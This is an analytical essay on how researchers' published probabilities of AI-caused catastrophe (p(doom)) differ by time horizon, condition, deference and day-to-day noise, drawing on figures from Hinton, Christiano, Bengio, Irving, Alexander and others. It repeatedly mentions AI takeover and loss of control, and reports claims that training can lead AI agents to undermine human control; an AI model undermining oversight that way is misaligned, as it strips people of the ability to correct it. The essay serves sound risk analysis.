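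### From Ord's century to Hubinger's decade

Toby Ord's estimate of one in six covered a much longer period, the next hundred years, and counted all causes. His figure for AI alone was one in ten. *The Precipice* came out in 2020, so the period ends around 2120. Growiec and Prettner gave the end date as 2100, which is twenty years too early. At a constant yearly risk, one in six over a century is about 13.6% over the first eighty years.

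A p(doom) estimate for the next hundred years covers most forecast dates for AGI, so a speaker who moves her AGI forecast from 2060 to 2040 may have no reason to change the estimate. Repeating it five years later also makes little difference, because five years is a small part of a hundred. Both the new forecast and the five-year gap matter a great deal when the estimate covers only ten years.

Evan Hubinger put his estimate at ">10% within the next decade" in a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He was replying to Jacob Coxon, who had written that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade".

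Hubinger's decade runs to September 2036, while Coxon's ends in 2029 or 2030. Hubinger began by saying that Coxon was correct, and the article opens with a warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade", so a reader could easily think Hubinger's 10% applies to Coxon's date. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% risk over Hubinger's ten years would mean a risk of about 4% by the end of 2030. Coxon gave no probability.

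Hubinger doesn't seem to think the risk is the same every year. Gaydio, a British radio station, quotes him as calling the risk from present models "low". He was worried about superintelligence, which AI systems might bring about by building smarter versions of themselves. He presumably expects more of the danger later in the decade, so dividing his 10% into ten yearly risks of about 1% would misrepresent his view.

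He also wrote that this process "is happening faster than we thought". That suggests he would have given a lower ten-year figure earlier, even if he had considered superintelligence just as dangerous then. His estimate for the next century might have barely changed.

The remark is only a hint about his earlier views. The older figures that Axios cited beside his came from other people, so they can't show whether he had become more worried. The article also gave no time horizons for them. Hinton has given his 10–20% for the next thirty years. At a constant yearly risk, a 10% chance within a decade would be about 27% over thirty years.

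If Hubinger gives another figure in 2028, we will need to know whether it covers the period to September 2036 or to 2038. His earlier figure, "over 10%", is also only a minimum. If he then says 30% for the period to 2036, he may have become more worried, or he may already have believed 30% when he gave the earlier figure.

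## On what condition

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% covers the next ten years, whether or not anyone builds superintelligence in that time. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* also quotes him as saying that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. If he thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving by 2036, and that AI could kill everyone only after it arrives, then his estimate of the risk given superintelligence is above 20%. If he is almost sure that it will arrive by then, the conditional and unconditional estimates are nearly the same.

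### Sooner or more dangerous

An unconditional figure for a date T combines a belief about when AGI will come with a belief about how dangerous it will be:

P(doom by T) = P(AGI by T) × P(doom by T | AGI by T) + P(no AGI by T) × P(doom by T | no AGI by T)

The last product is the probability of doom without AGI, such as from a war fought with narrower AI weapons. Many speakers treat it as zero. Joseph Carlsmith breaks the same kind of calculation into a longer chain of premises in his estimate for 2070.

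Suppose Clara gives a 65% chance that AGI arrives by 2050, and a 20% chance of doom by 2050 if it does. Her p(doom) for 2050 is 0.65 × 0.20, or 13%. Two years later, after a run of fast progress, she gives AGI by 2050 an 85% chance and still puts the risk given AGI at 20%. Her p(doom) is now 17%. It has risen by almost a third only because she has changed her mind about timing. If an interviewer had asked for her p(doom) "if we get AGI by 2050", she would have said 20% both times.

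| | AGI by 2050 at 65% | AGI by 2050 at 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Doom given AGI at 20% | 13% | 17% |
| Doom given AGI at 26% | 17% | 22% |

Clara could also have reached 17% by keeping her AGI forecast and raising the conditional risk to 26%. Someone who sees only her two published figures can't tell which estimate she changed. Her figure could also have stayed the same while her beliefs changed. If she had raised her AGI forecast to 85% and lowered the conditional risk to about 15%, she would have said 13% again.

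In practice, forecasters seldom change one input without changing the other. If AGI arrives in 2030, there are twenty years for things to go wrong before 2050, compared with one year if it arrives in 2049. Clara's probability of doom by 2050 given AGI by 2050 should therefore rise somewhat when she expects AGI sooner, even if she has not changed her mind about how dangerous each year after AGI is. She may also think that an early arrival leaves less time for safety research, which would be a change of view about the danger itself. A speaker can avoid the first effect by giving a probability of doom within a fixed number of years after AGI, as Christiano did.

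Doom without AGI affects p(doom) when the speaker counts disasters of every kind. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers a 30-year pause in AI development. He gives a 5% chance that humanity destroys itself with bioweapons in that time, 5% that it does so with nuclear weapons, and 5% that society declines into oblivion. He calls these fake numbers. If Clara used the 15% total for her futures without AGI, her two figures would be about 18% and 19%. Her 4-point rise would shrink to 1 point, because earlier AGI would also reduce the share of futures that carry this 15% risk.

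The effect of adding a condition such as "if AGI arrives" also depends on the period the question covers. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and thinkers concerned with existential risk, the median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. For someone with that forecast, adding the condition would double their p(doom) for the period to 2033 but hardly change it for the period to 2100, because they are probably close to certain that AGI will arrive by then.

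People can give similarly low figures for very different reasons. One reader of Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* commented that much of the probability people give to survival lies in futures where AI never becomes superhuman. Another suspected that some optimistic forecasters expect governments to ban or curb the technology. Both readers were guessing, but both kinds of forecaster are plausible, and they would react differently to the same news. If governments gave up on regulating AI, someone who says 2% because she expects a ban should raise her figure a lot, while someone who says 2% because he thinks language models are a dead end needn't change his.

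### Bengio's 20%

Yoshua Bengio told the Australian broadcaster ABC in July 2023 that he "got around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic". His inputs included a 50% chance that AI would reach human level within a decade, and a more than 50% chance that AI systems, or people using them, would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale.

Those two inputs multiply to more than 25%, which is above his answer of 20%. He must have allowed for something else, such as people fending off the attack, that reduced the product by at least a fifth. If all the risk he had in mind falls within the decade, his chance of catastrophe given human-level AI in that time was 40% (20% divided by 50%). If he also counted catastrophes after 2033, that figure was lower. In either case, his estimate covered more than AI takeover, because he included deliberate misuse.

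His later statements concern timing and urgency. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes a TED talk in which he said researchers had expected AI in decades or centuries, "but it might be just in a few years". In March 2026 he told Canada's House of Commons that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon". He has also compared the present course to Russian roulette, which should not be taken as an estimate of one in six. The article gives no new percentage from him.

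Bengio's TED remark doesn't establish that his forecast has changed since 2023, so it isn't grounds for updating his 20% p(doom). The long timescales he mentioned were what researchers "thought" in the past, and he already gave an even chance of human-level AI within ten years when he came up with the 20%. He may have made his big revision about timing before he published a p(doom). If his chance of human-level AI by 2033 had instead risen from 50% to 80% and his other inputs had stayed the same, his 20% would now be 32%. Growiec and Prettner's 2026 table still lists the 20%, which is best read as what he believed in 2023.

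### AGI or superintelligence

Speakers who give a conditional p(doom) don't all assume the same condition. Some assume only that somebody builds AGI or superintelligence. Others assume that nobody makes any further effort at safety, or that developers keep using today's techniques.

Even the choice between AGI and superintelligence can matter a lot. Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He also describes a strong kind of superintelligence that could make a century of technological progress in one year if it had its own laboratories and factories. He gives a 50% chance that the two will arrive less than ten years apart, and a 25% chance that the gap will be 50 years or more. On those numbers, many futures with AGI by 2050 won't have the stronger kind of AI by then. Someone who mainly fears the stronger kind should therefore give a lower probability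 of doom by 2050 given AGI than given superintelligence.

In October 2026, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, gave a 50% chance of doom if somebody creates superintelligence. Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, a Russian-language report based on a British newspaper article, leaves out that condition. It quotes him as giving about a 50% chance that superintelligence kills everyone, mostly because of what happens in the next few years to a decade.

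Irving's conditional and unconditional figures probably differ little, since he expects superintelligence in about two or three years. If he were 90% sure that it would come, his conditional 50% would mean an unconditional 45%. Someone who shared his view of the danger but gave superintelligence only a 30% chance would have an unconditional figure of 15%. Irving told 80,000 Hours that one could probably list fewer than ten people whose agreement would be enough to slow the race. If those people agreed never to build superintelligence, his unconditional figure should fall sharply, while his conditional one could stay at 50%.

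Irving used to answer "10–90%", as Glavred also reports, because he didn't think he could be more precise. He later decided that the honest answer was the middle of the range. A list showing 10–90% one year and 50% the next would suggest that his estimate had changed, when he had only chosen a point within the same range.

### What "no effort" means

Christiano's 2023 estimate of a 22% chance of AI takeover allowed for people doing their best to prevent it. A commenter on his post suggested separately estimating the chance that society responds effectively and the chance of disaster if it doesn't. The commenter put the latter at 95% or more, which left little room for news to raise it, so nearly all the changes in their overall figure came from judgements about society. The world's handling of COVID had made them more pessimistic, and some reactions to an open letter on AI that spring had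 made them slightly less so.

Christiano replied that he might put takeover at 50% if there were no policy effort at all to avoid it. He then corrected the comparison, since the 50% was for takeover by AI systems that people build and should be compared with his 15% for that route, not his 22% total. If that lack of effort continued indefinitely, he thought the chance of eventual takeover was "maybe more like 80-90%", provided nothing else went wrong first.

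| What Christiano supposed | Takeover by AI that people build | Takeover at any stage |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic efforts to prevent it | 15% | 22% |
| No effort to prevent it | About 50% | 80–90%, if the lack of effort continues indefinitely |

Christiano gave figures for takeover ranging from 15% to 90% in a single discussion. A reader who found the 22% in one article and the 80–90% in another might well conclude that he had come to agree with Yudkowsky.

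Christiano had little confidence in his numbers for a world with no effort to prevent an AI takeover, because he wasn't sure what he was supposing. He called the ambiguity "pretty serious" and said the supposition didn't seem fully coherent. For example, a company that tests a model before release because customers dislike products that misbehave is doing ordinary business, but the testing might also prevent a takeover. At first he had ruled out only policy efforts, so companies could still act from commercial motives or because their staff were worried. When someone asked for details, he said he was imagining that developers could sell AI to police forces and armies to enforce the law and win wars, but that governments would not pass a large body of new laws against AI. Such assumptions affect the probability because they change how much protection remains.

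The reader then explained that the 95% rested on a different assumption, that people would try some measures and these would be insufficient. That assumption largely determines the answer, because if the measures don't reliably prevent disaster, only luck could save anybody. The gap between Christiano's 50% and the reader's 95% therefore exaggerates their disagreement. Christiano still thought part of the disagreement was real, because no argument had persuaded him that takeover was the strong default.

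### Christiano in September 2026

Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, with a seat on its safety and security committee. In the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he called alignment "a difficult technical problem". He was much blunter in his own post, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026). If we build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he wrote, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and most people could then die.

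Axios quoted these sentences in the same article as the figures from Hinton, Amodei and Hubinger. Christiano's statement isn't comparable with those figures because it describes what would follow if developers built superintelligence without solving a problem he hopes they will solve. The article left out the unconditional estimates from the same post, in which he put the chance of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" brought on by rapid acceleration in AI capabilities at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He described these as all-things-considered numbers that convey roughly how big he thinks the problem is, and did not claim to have a model that produces precise or stable estimates.

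Going by the two numbers, he expects the danger to grow. A steady risk of 4% a year would add up to about 11.5% over three years, so his 15% implies an average of nearly 6% for each of the later two years. This fits his view in the post that AI might fully automate AI research in anywhere from several months to several years, and that a rapid rise to superintelligence could follow.

It is harder to say how far he has moved since 2023, because he gave no three-year estimate in his 2023 post to compare with the new one. His words are good evidence that he has revised something. He wrote "I now believe" there is a meaningful risk in the very near term, citing the recent trajectory of capabilities and the continued difficulty of alignment.

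The 15% for the next three years matches the 15% he gave in 2023 for takeover by AI that people build, but the earlier figure had no calendar date, so the match doesn't show that his view is unchanged. Whether his total has gone up depends on how much risk he sees after the three years. Suppose he gives a 50% chance that AI research is fully automated within three years, and thinks loss of control can come only after automation. His 15% then implies a 30% risk if automation comes in that period. If he puts the risk at 14% when automation comes later, his total is still 22%. If he thinks later automation would be just as dangerous, his total is 30%.

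The conditional sentence can't show whether he changed his mind either. "Expect" normally means "think more likely than not", so his estimate seems to have risen from about 50% to something higher. But in 2023 he was supposing that nobody tried to avoid takeover, and he left open the possibility that the problem would turn out to be easy. In 2026 he was supposing superintelligence in particular, and alignment no more robust than it is now. He might have given a higher estimate in 2023 too if he had been asked to suppose the same things.

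His remarks about how hard the problem is are more informative. In 2023 he wrote that he had little sympathy for people confident that the risk was real and hard to fix, or for people confident of the opposite. In the 2026 statement he wrote that public evidence from recent incidents suggests training can lead AI agents to undermine human control, which had long seemed possible in theory. He has probably become more worried about misalignment itself as well as its timing, but these two posts aren't enough to measure that change. Tone is a poor guide to it. Commenters noted that he had softened his wording because he was now a director, though one still found the post stark compared with his earlier writing.

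### Alexander's 20%, 44% and 50%

Alexander varies the amount of safety work less drastically than Christiano did. He considers a "point of no return", after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 50% chance that the first AIs to pass that point would want to eliminate humanity if companies pursued safety only as far as normal corporate incentives encouraged. Given companies' current efforts, he gives 20%.

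The 30-point difference between these answers is his estimate of what the extra effort achieves. He thinks further gains are possible, and that a really good alignment team with plenty of computing power and years to work would make p(doom) 20 percentage points lower than a mediocre team that its company treats as an afterthought.

Next he considers futures in which those first AIs don't eliminate humanity. He gives "an additional 30% chance" that they permanently curtail human potential in some other way, or that something else goes wrong on the way to superintelligence, such as a nuclear war. The sentence begins with "if", which suggests that the 30% applies only to the futures that are left once elimination is ruled out. On that reading, and treating every AI that wants to eliminate humanity as one that succeeds, the total is:

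0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44

The word "additional" suggests instead that he is adding 30 points to the 20:

0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50

Grammatically, 44% is the more natural reading. His other estimates don't show which total he meant, since his 40% chance that the world of 2100 looks like utopia to its inhabitants is compatible with both. On the second reading, the chance that things go wrong if there is no elimination would be 0.30 / 0.80, or 37.5%.

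Both sums also depend on treating "want to eliminate" as "eliminate". This is natural given Alexander's definition of the point of no return, because humans could no longer stop such an AI. But another AI with different values might stop it, or it might wait because it still needs people to run its power plants and data centres. If only half of the AIs that want to eliminate humanity ever do so, the probability of extinction by this route is 10%. Applying the 30% to the other 90% of futures gives a total of 37%.

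When Alexander refers to his p(doom), he means the 20%. He gave the same figure before he thought an international pause in AI development was realistic. He now gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before the point of no return. If a pause removed the danger altogether, his 20% should fall to 0.60 × 0.20, or 12%. He works through this calculation but rejects it because he thinks a pause is more likely in futures that would have gone well anyway. He also thinks that a pause would mostly delay the danger, perhaps by centuries, and that delay does not lower p(doom).

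He writes that his actual estimate is a few points above 20% if there is no pause, and a few points below 20% once he allows for the chance of one. He rounds both to 20%, partly because people object to a figure as specific as 18%. Estimates of 22% and 18% would imply a 12% chance of doom even in the futures with a pause. He admits that he may be too attached to a number that sounds neither too high nor too low. His published p(doom) has therefore stayed the same even though, by his own account, his belief changed slightly.

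### The dispute over "present techniques"

Some of the highest p(doom) figures assume that developers carry on as they are. International Business Times summarises Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as arguing that everyone dies if laboratories build superhuman AI with present methods. *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025) reports that Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave extinction a probability of "at least 95%" if current trends continue, though the article's headline omits that condition.

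A LessWrong contributor has proposed that people always give two numbers. The first is the probability of doom if somebody builds superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques, and the second is the overall probability of doom. The contributor argues that a single number combines two separate questions, how hard it is to survive superintelligence and how competently humanity will handle it.

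A commenter objected that developers will build superintelligence with the techniques they have at the time, not present ones. A large part of the question is whether those later techniques will be good enough, so an estimate that assumes present techniques could drastically overstate the risk. Suppose a researcher thinks present techniques would lead to doom 80% of the time. She also thinks there is a 70% chance that better ones will replace them, which would cut the risk to 15%. Her overall figure is 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.15, or about 35%. Anyone who quoted the 80% as her overall forecast would more than double her estimate.

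The commenter accepted that there is nothing wrong with asking about situations more dangerous than the one we expect, but worried that one person would quote an answer about present techniques and another would take it as a prediction of where things are heading. The objection is sound against that misuse. How much the answer about present techniques differs from the prediction varies widely from person to person.

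Defenders of the question can reply that it tests whether anyone needs new techniques. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page of quotations on If Anyone Builds It, the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, includes a statement that today's methods rely on people supervising AI and "will not scale to superintelligence" because people won't be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. A person can accept this, give a very high figure for present techniques, and still expect researchers to find something better in time. The reply is stronger for those who expect superintelligence soon. If it comes in two or three years, as Irving expects, developers will have little time to replace their current methods, and the two numbers should be closer together.

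Others dispute the conditional figure itself. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that AI takeover is plausible but rejects the case for putting its probability above 98%. This disagreement is about how dangerous the technology is, so giving a second number for the overall risk wouldn't resolve it.

Yudkowsky dislikes p(doom) and would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction, with no probability attached. Commenters pointed out that a policy only makes extinction more or less likely, so two people could name the same treaty while one thinks it would cut the risk to 10% and the other to 1%. They would still need to give probabilities to discover that they disagree.

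Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, has given one figure with a condition of this kind and one without. The unconditional figure, 25%, came first and appears in the title of Shapira's *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*. NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years* reports that in October 2026 Turner gave a one-in-three chance that AI kills humanity within ten years. He said he was there to describe what happens "if we keep creating AI the way we are doing", and that the outcome "depends on what we do next".

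If Turner's 25% included the possibility that developers would change course and his one in three assumed they would not, he could have held both estimates at once. Suppose he thinks a change of course would cut the risk to 10%. Then an overall risk of 25% implies a 64% chance that developers carry on as they are. If he thinks a change of course would remove the risk entirely, that chance is 75%. Both are reasonable beliefs, so the rise from 25% to 33% is weak evidence that he has become more worried. The rise could be counted as a revision only if he restated one of the figures under the other's condition and over the same ten years.

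## Whose judgement a figure reports and how firm it is

A person can give two different figures for the same outcome, date and condition if they adjust only one of them for other people's opinions. In a single answer in June 2024, Geoffrey Hinton said he thought the risk was more than 50%, but gave 10–20% after allowing for the opinions of everybody he knew.

### Impressions and beliefs

The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Independent impression* distinguishes an independent impression, which leaves out any deference to what other people believe, from an all-things-considered belief, which allows for it. Gregory Lewis drew the same distinction in an essay on modesty. According to the entry, he called the two "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered".

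An independent impression can still draw on other people's arguments. If a sceptic shows Anna a flaw in her reasoning and she lowers her estimate, her impression has changed. If she lowers it just because the sceptic is well informed and says 1%, only her all-things-considered belief has changed. The philosophy paper *Six Roles for Inclination* describes a person in this position, who accepts that the experts are probably right although his original view still seems right to him. The paper argues that keeping such "inclinations" can make a group of inquirers more accurate.

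A group can count the same opinions twice when its members report only beliefs they have already adjusted for each other's views. Suppose four researchers each put extinction at 5% and a fifth puts it at 55%, for an average of 15%. After comparing figures, each moves halfway to the average, so the four say 10% and the fifth says 35%. That may be a sensible response to disagreement. But if they meet again a year later, treat the adjusted figures as fresh opinions and move halfway once more, the four reach 12.5% and the fifth 25%. The fifth researcher's figures of 55%, 35% and 25% then look like those of someone gradually reassured by events, even though nobody in the group has learned anything about AI.

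Paul Christiano has used "all-things-considered" in a different sense. When a reader asked about his 2023 figures, he used the phrase to mean that he had already accounted for efforts to prevent disaster. We can't tell from this whether he had also adjusted the figures for other people's views. When he used the phrase again for his 2026 figures, he could have meant that he had accounted for prevention efforts, other people's views, or both.

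### Hinton from 2023 to 2026

Hinton at first declined to give a number. In March 2023 an interviewer asked him for the chances of AI "just wiping out humanity". He said they were somewhere between naught and 100 percent, laughed, and added that it was "not inconceivable". *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* transcribes the exchange because news articles often left out the context. In a television interview that October, he said he couldn't see a path that guarantees safety (Fortune, 2023). He also gave a figure of about 10% that year, according to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋：AI灭绝人类的概率，是10%到20%* on the Chinese site DoNews.

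On 14 June 2024, BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024) gave even odds in its headline that AI would become smarter than people, which would not necessarily kill anyone. Hinton did fear where this might lead. He told BNN Bloomberg that if chatbots competed for data centres, the most self-interested would win and people would be "left in the dust".

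Later that month he answered questions at METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, and this time he discussed the existential threat itself. He said he actually thought the risk was more than 50%, "but I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less". He added that a plausible figure that took account of everybody he knew was "sort of 10 to 20%".

That December, BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme asked him whether his view of a possible AI apocalypse had changed. "Not really, 10% to 20%," he replied. When the conversation turned to whether the odds had gone up, he said "If anything", and added that people had never had to deal with things more intelligent than themselves. NDTV reported the figure as the chance of human extinction within thirty years.

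He kept the range in 2025 but applied it to AI taking over. In April he gave a 10–20% chance "that these things will take over, but that's just a wild guess", according to TechSpot. In December he told CNN that he was more worried than before because AI had progressed faster than he expected and had become better at reasoning and deceiving people. Yet Storyboard18 reports that in the same interview he still put the chance of a takeover at 10–20%.

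NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* reports that in September 2026 Victoria Derbyshire of the BBC's *Newsnight* asked him if he put the risk of AI wiping out humanity within ten years above 10%. He said that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" and that nobody knew how to make a sensible one. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he also said it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%. A month later, after his interview with the Guardian, DoNews again reported a figure of 10–20%, for extinction in the next few decades.

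| Date | Figure | Outcome | Horizon | Standpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | No number | AI wipes out humanity | None | His own view |
| 2023 | About 10% | AI destroys humanity | Unclear | Unclear |
| October 2023 | No number | Robots take over | None | His own view |
| 14 June 2024 | 50–50 | AI outsmarts humanity | Unclear | Apparently his own view |
| Late June 2024 | Over 50% | "Existential threat" | None | Independent impression |
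| Late June 2024 | 10–20% | "Existential threat" | None | Adjusted for others' opinions |
| December 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction | 30 years | Unclear |
| April 2025 | 10–20% | AI takes over | None | "A wild guess" |
| December 2025 | 10–20% | AI takes over | None | Unclear |
| September 2026 | 10% | All humans die | 10 years | His comment on somebody else's estimate |
| October 2026 | 10–20% | Human extinction | A few decades | A way to convey serious risk |

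Other outlets have attached further conditions and dates to his numbers. Fortune describes the 10–20% as the chance that AI wipes out humans after superintelligence is developed. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* summarises a talk in which he put the chance of catastrophic outcomes within twenty years at 20%. Both are paraphrases, so they are weaker evidence of what he meant than his quoted answers.

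### A rise from 10% or a fall from 50%

News reports disagree about whether Hinton raised or lowered his estimate in December 2024. NDTV called his 10–20% an increase from an earlier 10%, and DoNews still described it as an increase almost two years later. The newsletter *What Are the Odds?* instead describes a decrease from a "roughly 50%" chance of AI taking over, which it dates to 2023, and interprets the lower figure as a sign that he thinks the field is responding to warnings.

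His words in the interview support neither account. He answered "Not really" when the BBC asked whether his view had changed, and he had given the same 10–20% six months earlier. His phrase "If anything" suggests at most a slight move upward, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of thirty points or more.

The apparent fall in Hinton's p(doom) probably comes from mixing two kinds of estimate. On the same day in June 2024, he held the higher figure as his own impression and the lower one as a figure adjusted for other people's opinions. Putting the first beside the second in a time series would show a collapse that never took place. A rise is more plausible, since he may have moved from 10% to 10–20% at some point before June 2024. But we don't know whether his 2023 figure already allowed for other people's views, or whether he would have called 10–20% wrong in 2023.

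Even the June answer is ambiguous. "I don't say that" could mean that he had lowered his own estimate out of respect for those who disagreed, or that he still believed the higher figure but thought it unwise to repeat. His next sentence, about taking everybody's opinions into account, makes the first reading more likely.

Deference on this scale would hide most changes in his own thinking. Suppose his independent impression is 55%, the people he listens to average 5%, and he gives his own view a weight of one fifth. His adjusted figure is 0.2 × 55 + 0.8 × 5, or 15%. If new evidence raises his own impression to 80%, the adjusted figure rises to just 20%, which is still within the range he has been giving. If his own impression stays at 55% while the others' average goes from 5% to 10%, his figure rises to 19%. Someone who saw only the adjusted figure could therefore hardly tell a large change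 in his own view from a small change in his colleagues' views. This may be why he told CNN that he was more worried but repeated his old number, though he may also have repeated it out of habit.

The *Newsnight* answer is better evidence that Hinton changed his mind, but about timing. He said he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), a Chinese report based on Business Insider's. His 10% also covered a much shorter period than the 10–20% of December 2024. At a constant yearly risk, 10–20% over thirty years is about 3.5–7% over ten, so a list that showed his estimate falling to the bottom of its old range would have the direction wrong. The size of the change is less clear, because someone whose own estimate is 25% could also call 10% "not unreasonable".

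In the Guardian interview, quoted in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*, Hinton has since said that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, and that "the point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk". He was also campaigning at the time, and *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. A figure of 10% conveys a serious risk as well as 20% does, so he has little reason to adjust a familiar figure whenever his belief shifts by a few points.

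### Different answers on different days

Christiano warned in 2023 that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. He said his number sometimes changes because he has considered new evidence, but normally because it is an imprecise expression of his belief. He told readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure.

One way to take that literally is to round every figure to the nearest of 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100%, each about three times the one before. His 15% for takeover by AI that people build then becomes 10%, while his 22% for any takeover and his 46% for an irreversibly ruined future both become 30%. We still know that he thinks a ruined future is more likely than a takeover, because he counts every takeover as a ruined future. But if he had given 22% and 46% in answer to the same question in two different years, we could learn very little from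 the gap about whether his belief had changed.

Noise of this kind can look like a change of mind. Suppose someone's belief never changes, but she answers 33%, 50% or 66% with equal probability each time she is asked for her p(doom). Two interviews give nine equally likely pairs of answers. The answers match in three pairs, differ by 16 or 17 points in four, and differ by 33 points in two. So she will seem to have changed her mind in two thirds of cases, and in one case in nine her p(doom) will seem to have doubled.

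Noise can also hide a real change. Suppose her belief rises by 17 points between the interviews, so that the second time she answers 50%, 66% or 83%. A reader would miss the rise in three of the nine possible pairs of answers, because her second answer equals her first in two of them and is lower in the third.

Asking more often would help, but her answers have a standard deviation of about 13.5 points. To detect a 10-point change with reasonable confidence, an interviewer would need roughly fifteen independent answers before the change and fifteen after it. Real answers wouldn't be independent, because people remember what they said last time. One of Christiano's readers made a more practical proposal, to give the average and the usual spread together, such as "50%, typically between 33% and 66%".

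An estimate of 5% cannot fall by 17 points, so it is better to compare lower figures by their odds. At 33% the odds are 1 to 2, at 50% they are even, and at 66% they are about 2 to 1. Christiano's daily variation therefore halves or doubles his odds. The same variation around 10% would produce answers from about 5% to 18%. Vitalik Buterin's moves between 8% and 12% fit inside that band, as does most of Hinton's range. Somebody who has worked through a detailed model may vary much less than Christiano.

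Scott Alexander has also described his estimate as unstable. In March 2023 he wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he went "back and forth more than I can really justify" but would say about 33% if forced. His 2026 figure was 20%, which halves the odds. Even if both figures answered the same question, the difference is no larger than a change Christiano might make overnight.

### Ranges that are not forecasts

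Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, appears on lists of p(doom) values at 10–90%. He gave the range in August 2022, while discussing a scenario in which developers build transformative AI very soon. He wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of AI takeover in that scenario below 10% or above 90%. The range covers the estimates he thought a person could reasonably hold, and his own could have been 20% or 70%.

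The following March, Astral Codex Ten listed Karnofsky at 50% "on a somewhat related question". He could have given both answers at the same time, so the two entries don't show that he had narrowed his view in the meantime. But a later answer of 95% for the 2022 scenario would contradict what he had said about reasonable confidence, so he would have to have changed his mind about something.

He expressed firmness differently in an earlier forecast about when AI would arrive. In 2016 he put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness", setting a lower minimum for the claim he held more firmly. A commenter on Joseph Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected to giving only the lower bound, and complained more broadly that people in effective altruism had publicly understated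 such probabilities. Giving only a lower bound also distorts records, because someone who believes 40% throughout can say "at least 10%" one year and "40%" the next, and seem to have quadrupled her estimate.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a proportionally still wider range. Discussing the chance that badly made AI would cause human extinction, he said in a 2011 interview that the answer depended a lot on definitions, and that extinction within a year of something like human-level AI was very different from extinction within a million years. For extinction within a year, he said, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He didn't think anybody had a good estimate. At least one online list dates this answer to May 2025, so a reader could mistake it for a recent view.

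If Legg now said 20%, he wouldn't necessarily have revised his estimate. We can't tell from his 2011 range of 5% to 50% what he would have said if the interviewer had insisted on one number. A figure of 20% would be a fall from the ordinary average of the two ends, 27.5%, but almost no change from the roughly 19% given by the geometric mean of their odds.

A person may have learned something even if their new figure falls inside their old range. Someone who moves from "5–50%" to "18–22%" has become much more confident in their estimate, perhaps after years of study, even if their best guess has hardly changed. Lists that give only the midpoint of each range omit this gain in confidence, and may show a change in the person's best guess that didn't happen.

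### Whether rough numbers are worth tracking

A researcher who replied to Christiano's 2023 post with their own estimates noticed that many were close to his. The researcher took this mainly as a sign of how little people can convey with explicit probabilities on this subject. The two still disagreed on an important point, as the researcher was more sceptical that humanity would ruin its future without an AI takeover. Christiano thought his figures did little more than quantify his basic stance. He had published them largely because listeners misread some numbers he gave on a podcast.

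*Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called doom predictions "hurtful" in September 2026. He later said of Hinton's figure, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific", according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning that AI could* (2026). Hinton agrees that nobody can calculate the risk, but he thinks this counts equally against Huang, who has insisted that there is virtually no chance of AI causing human extinction by 2030. Hinton is right that not knowing the risk doesn't justify a figure near zero, but Huang's objection still applies to anyone who treats a move from 10% to 15% as a measurement.

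Rough numbers are still useful for showing large disagreements. Yann LeCun's figure of under 0.01% and Hinton's 10% differ by a factor of more than a thousand in odds. That is far more than could be explained by daily noise like Christiano's or by differences in definition like one commenter's. Daily noise accounts for a factor of about four at most, and the commenter's figure was six times as high for doom of any kind at any date as for extinction by 2050.

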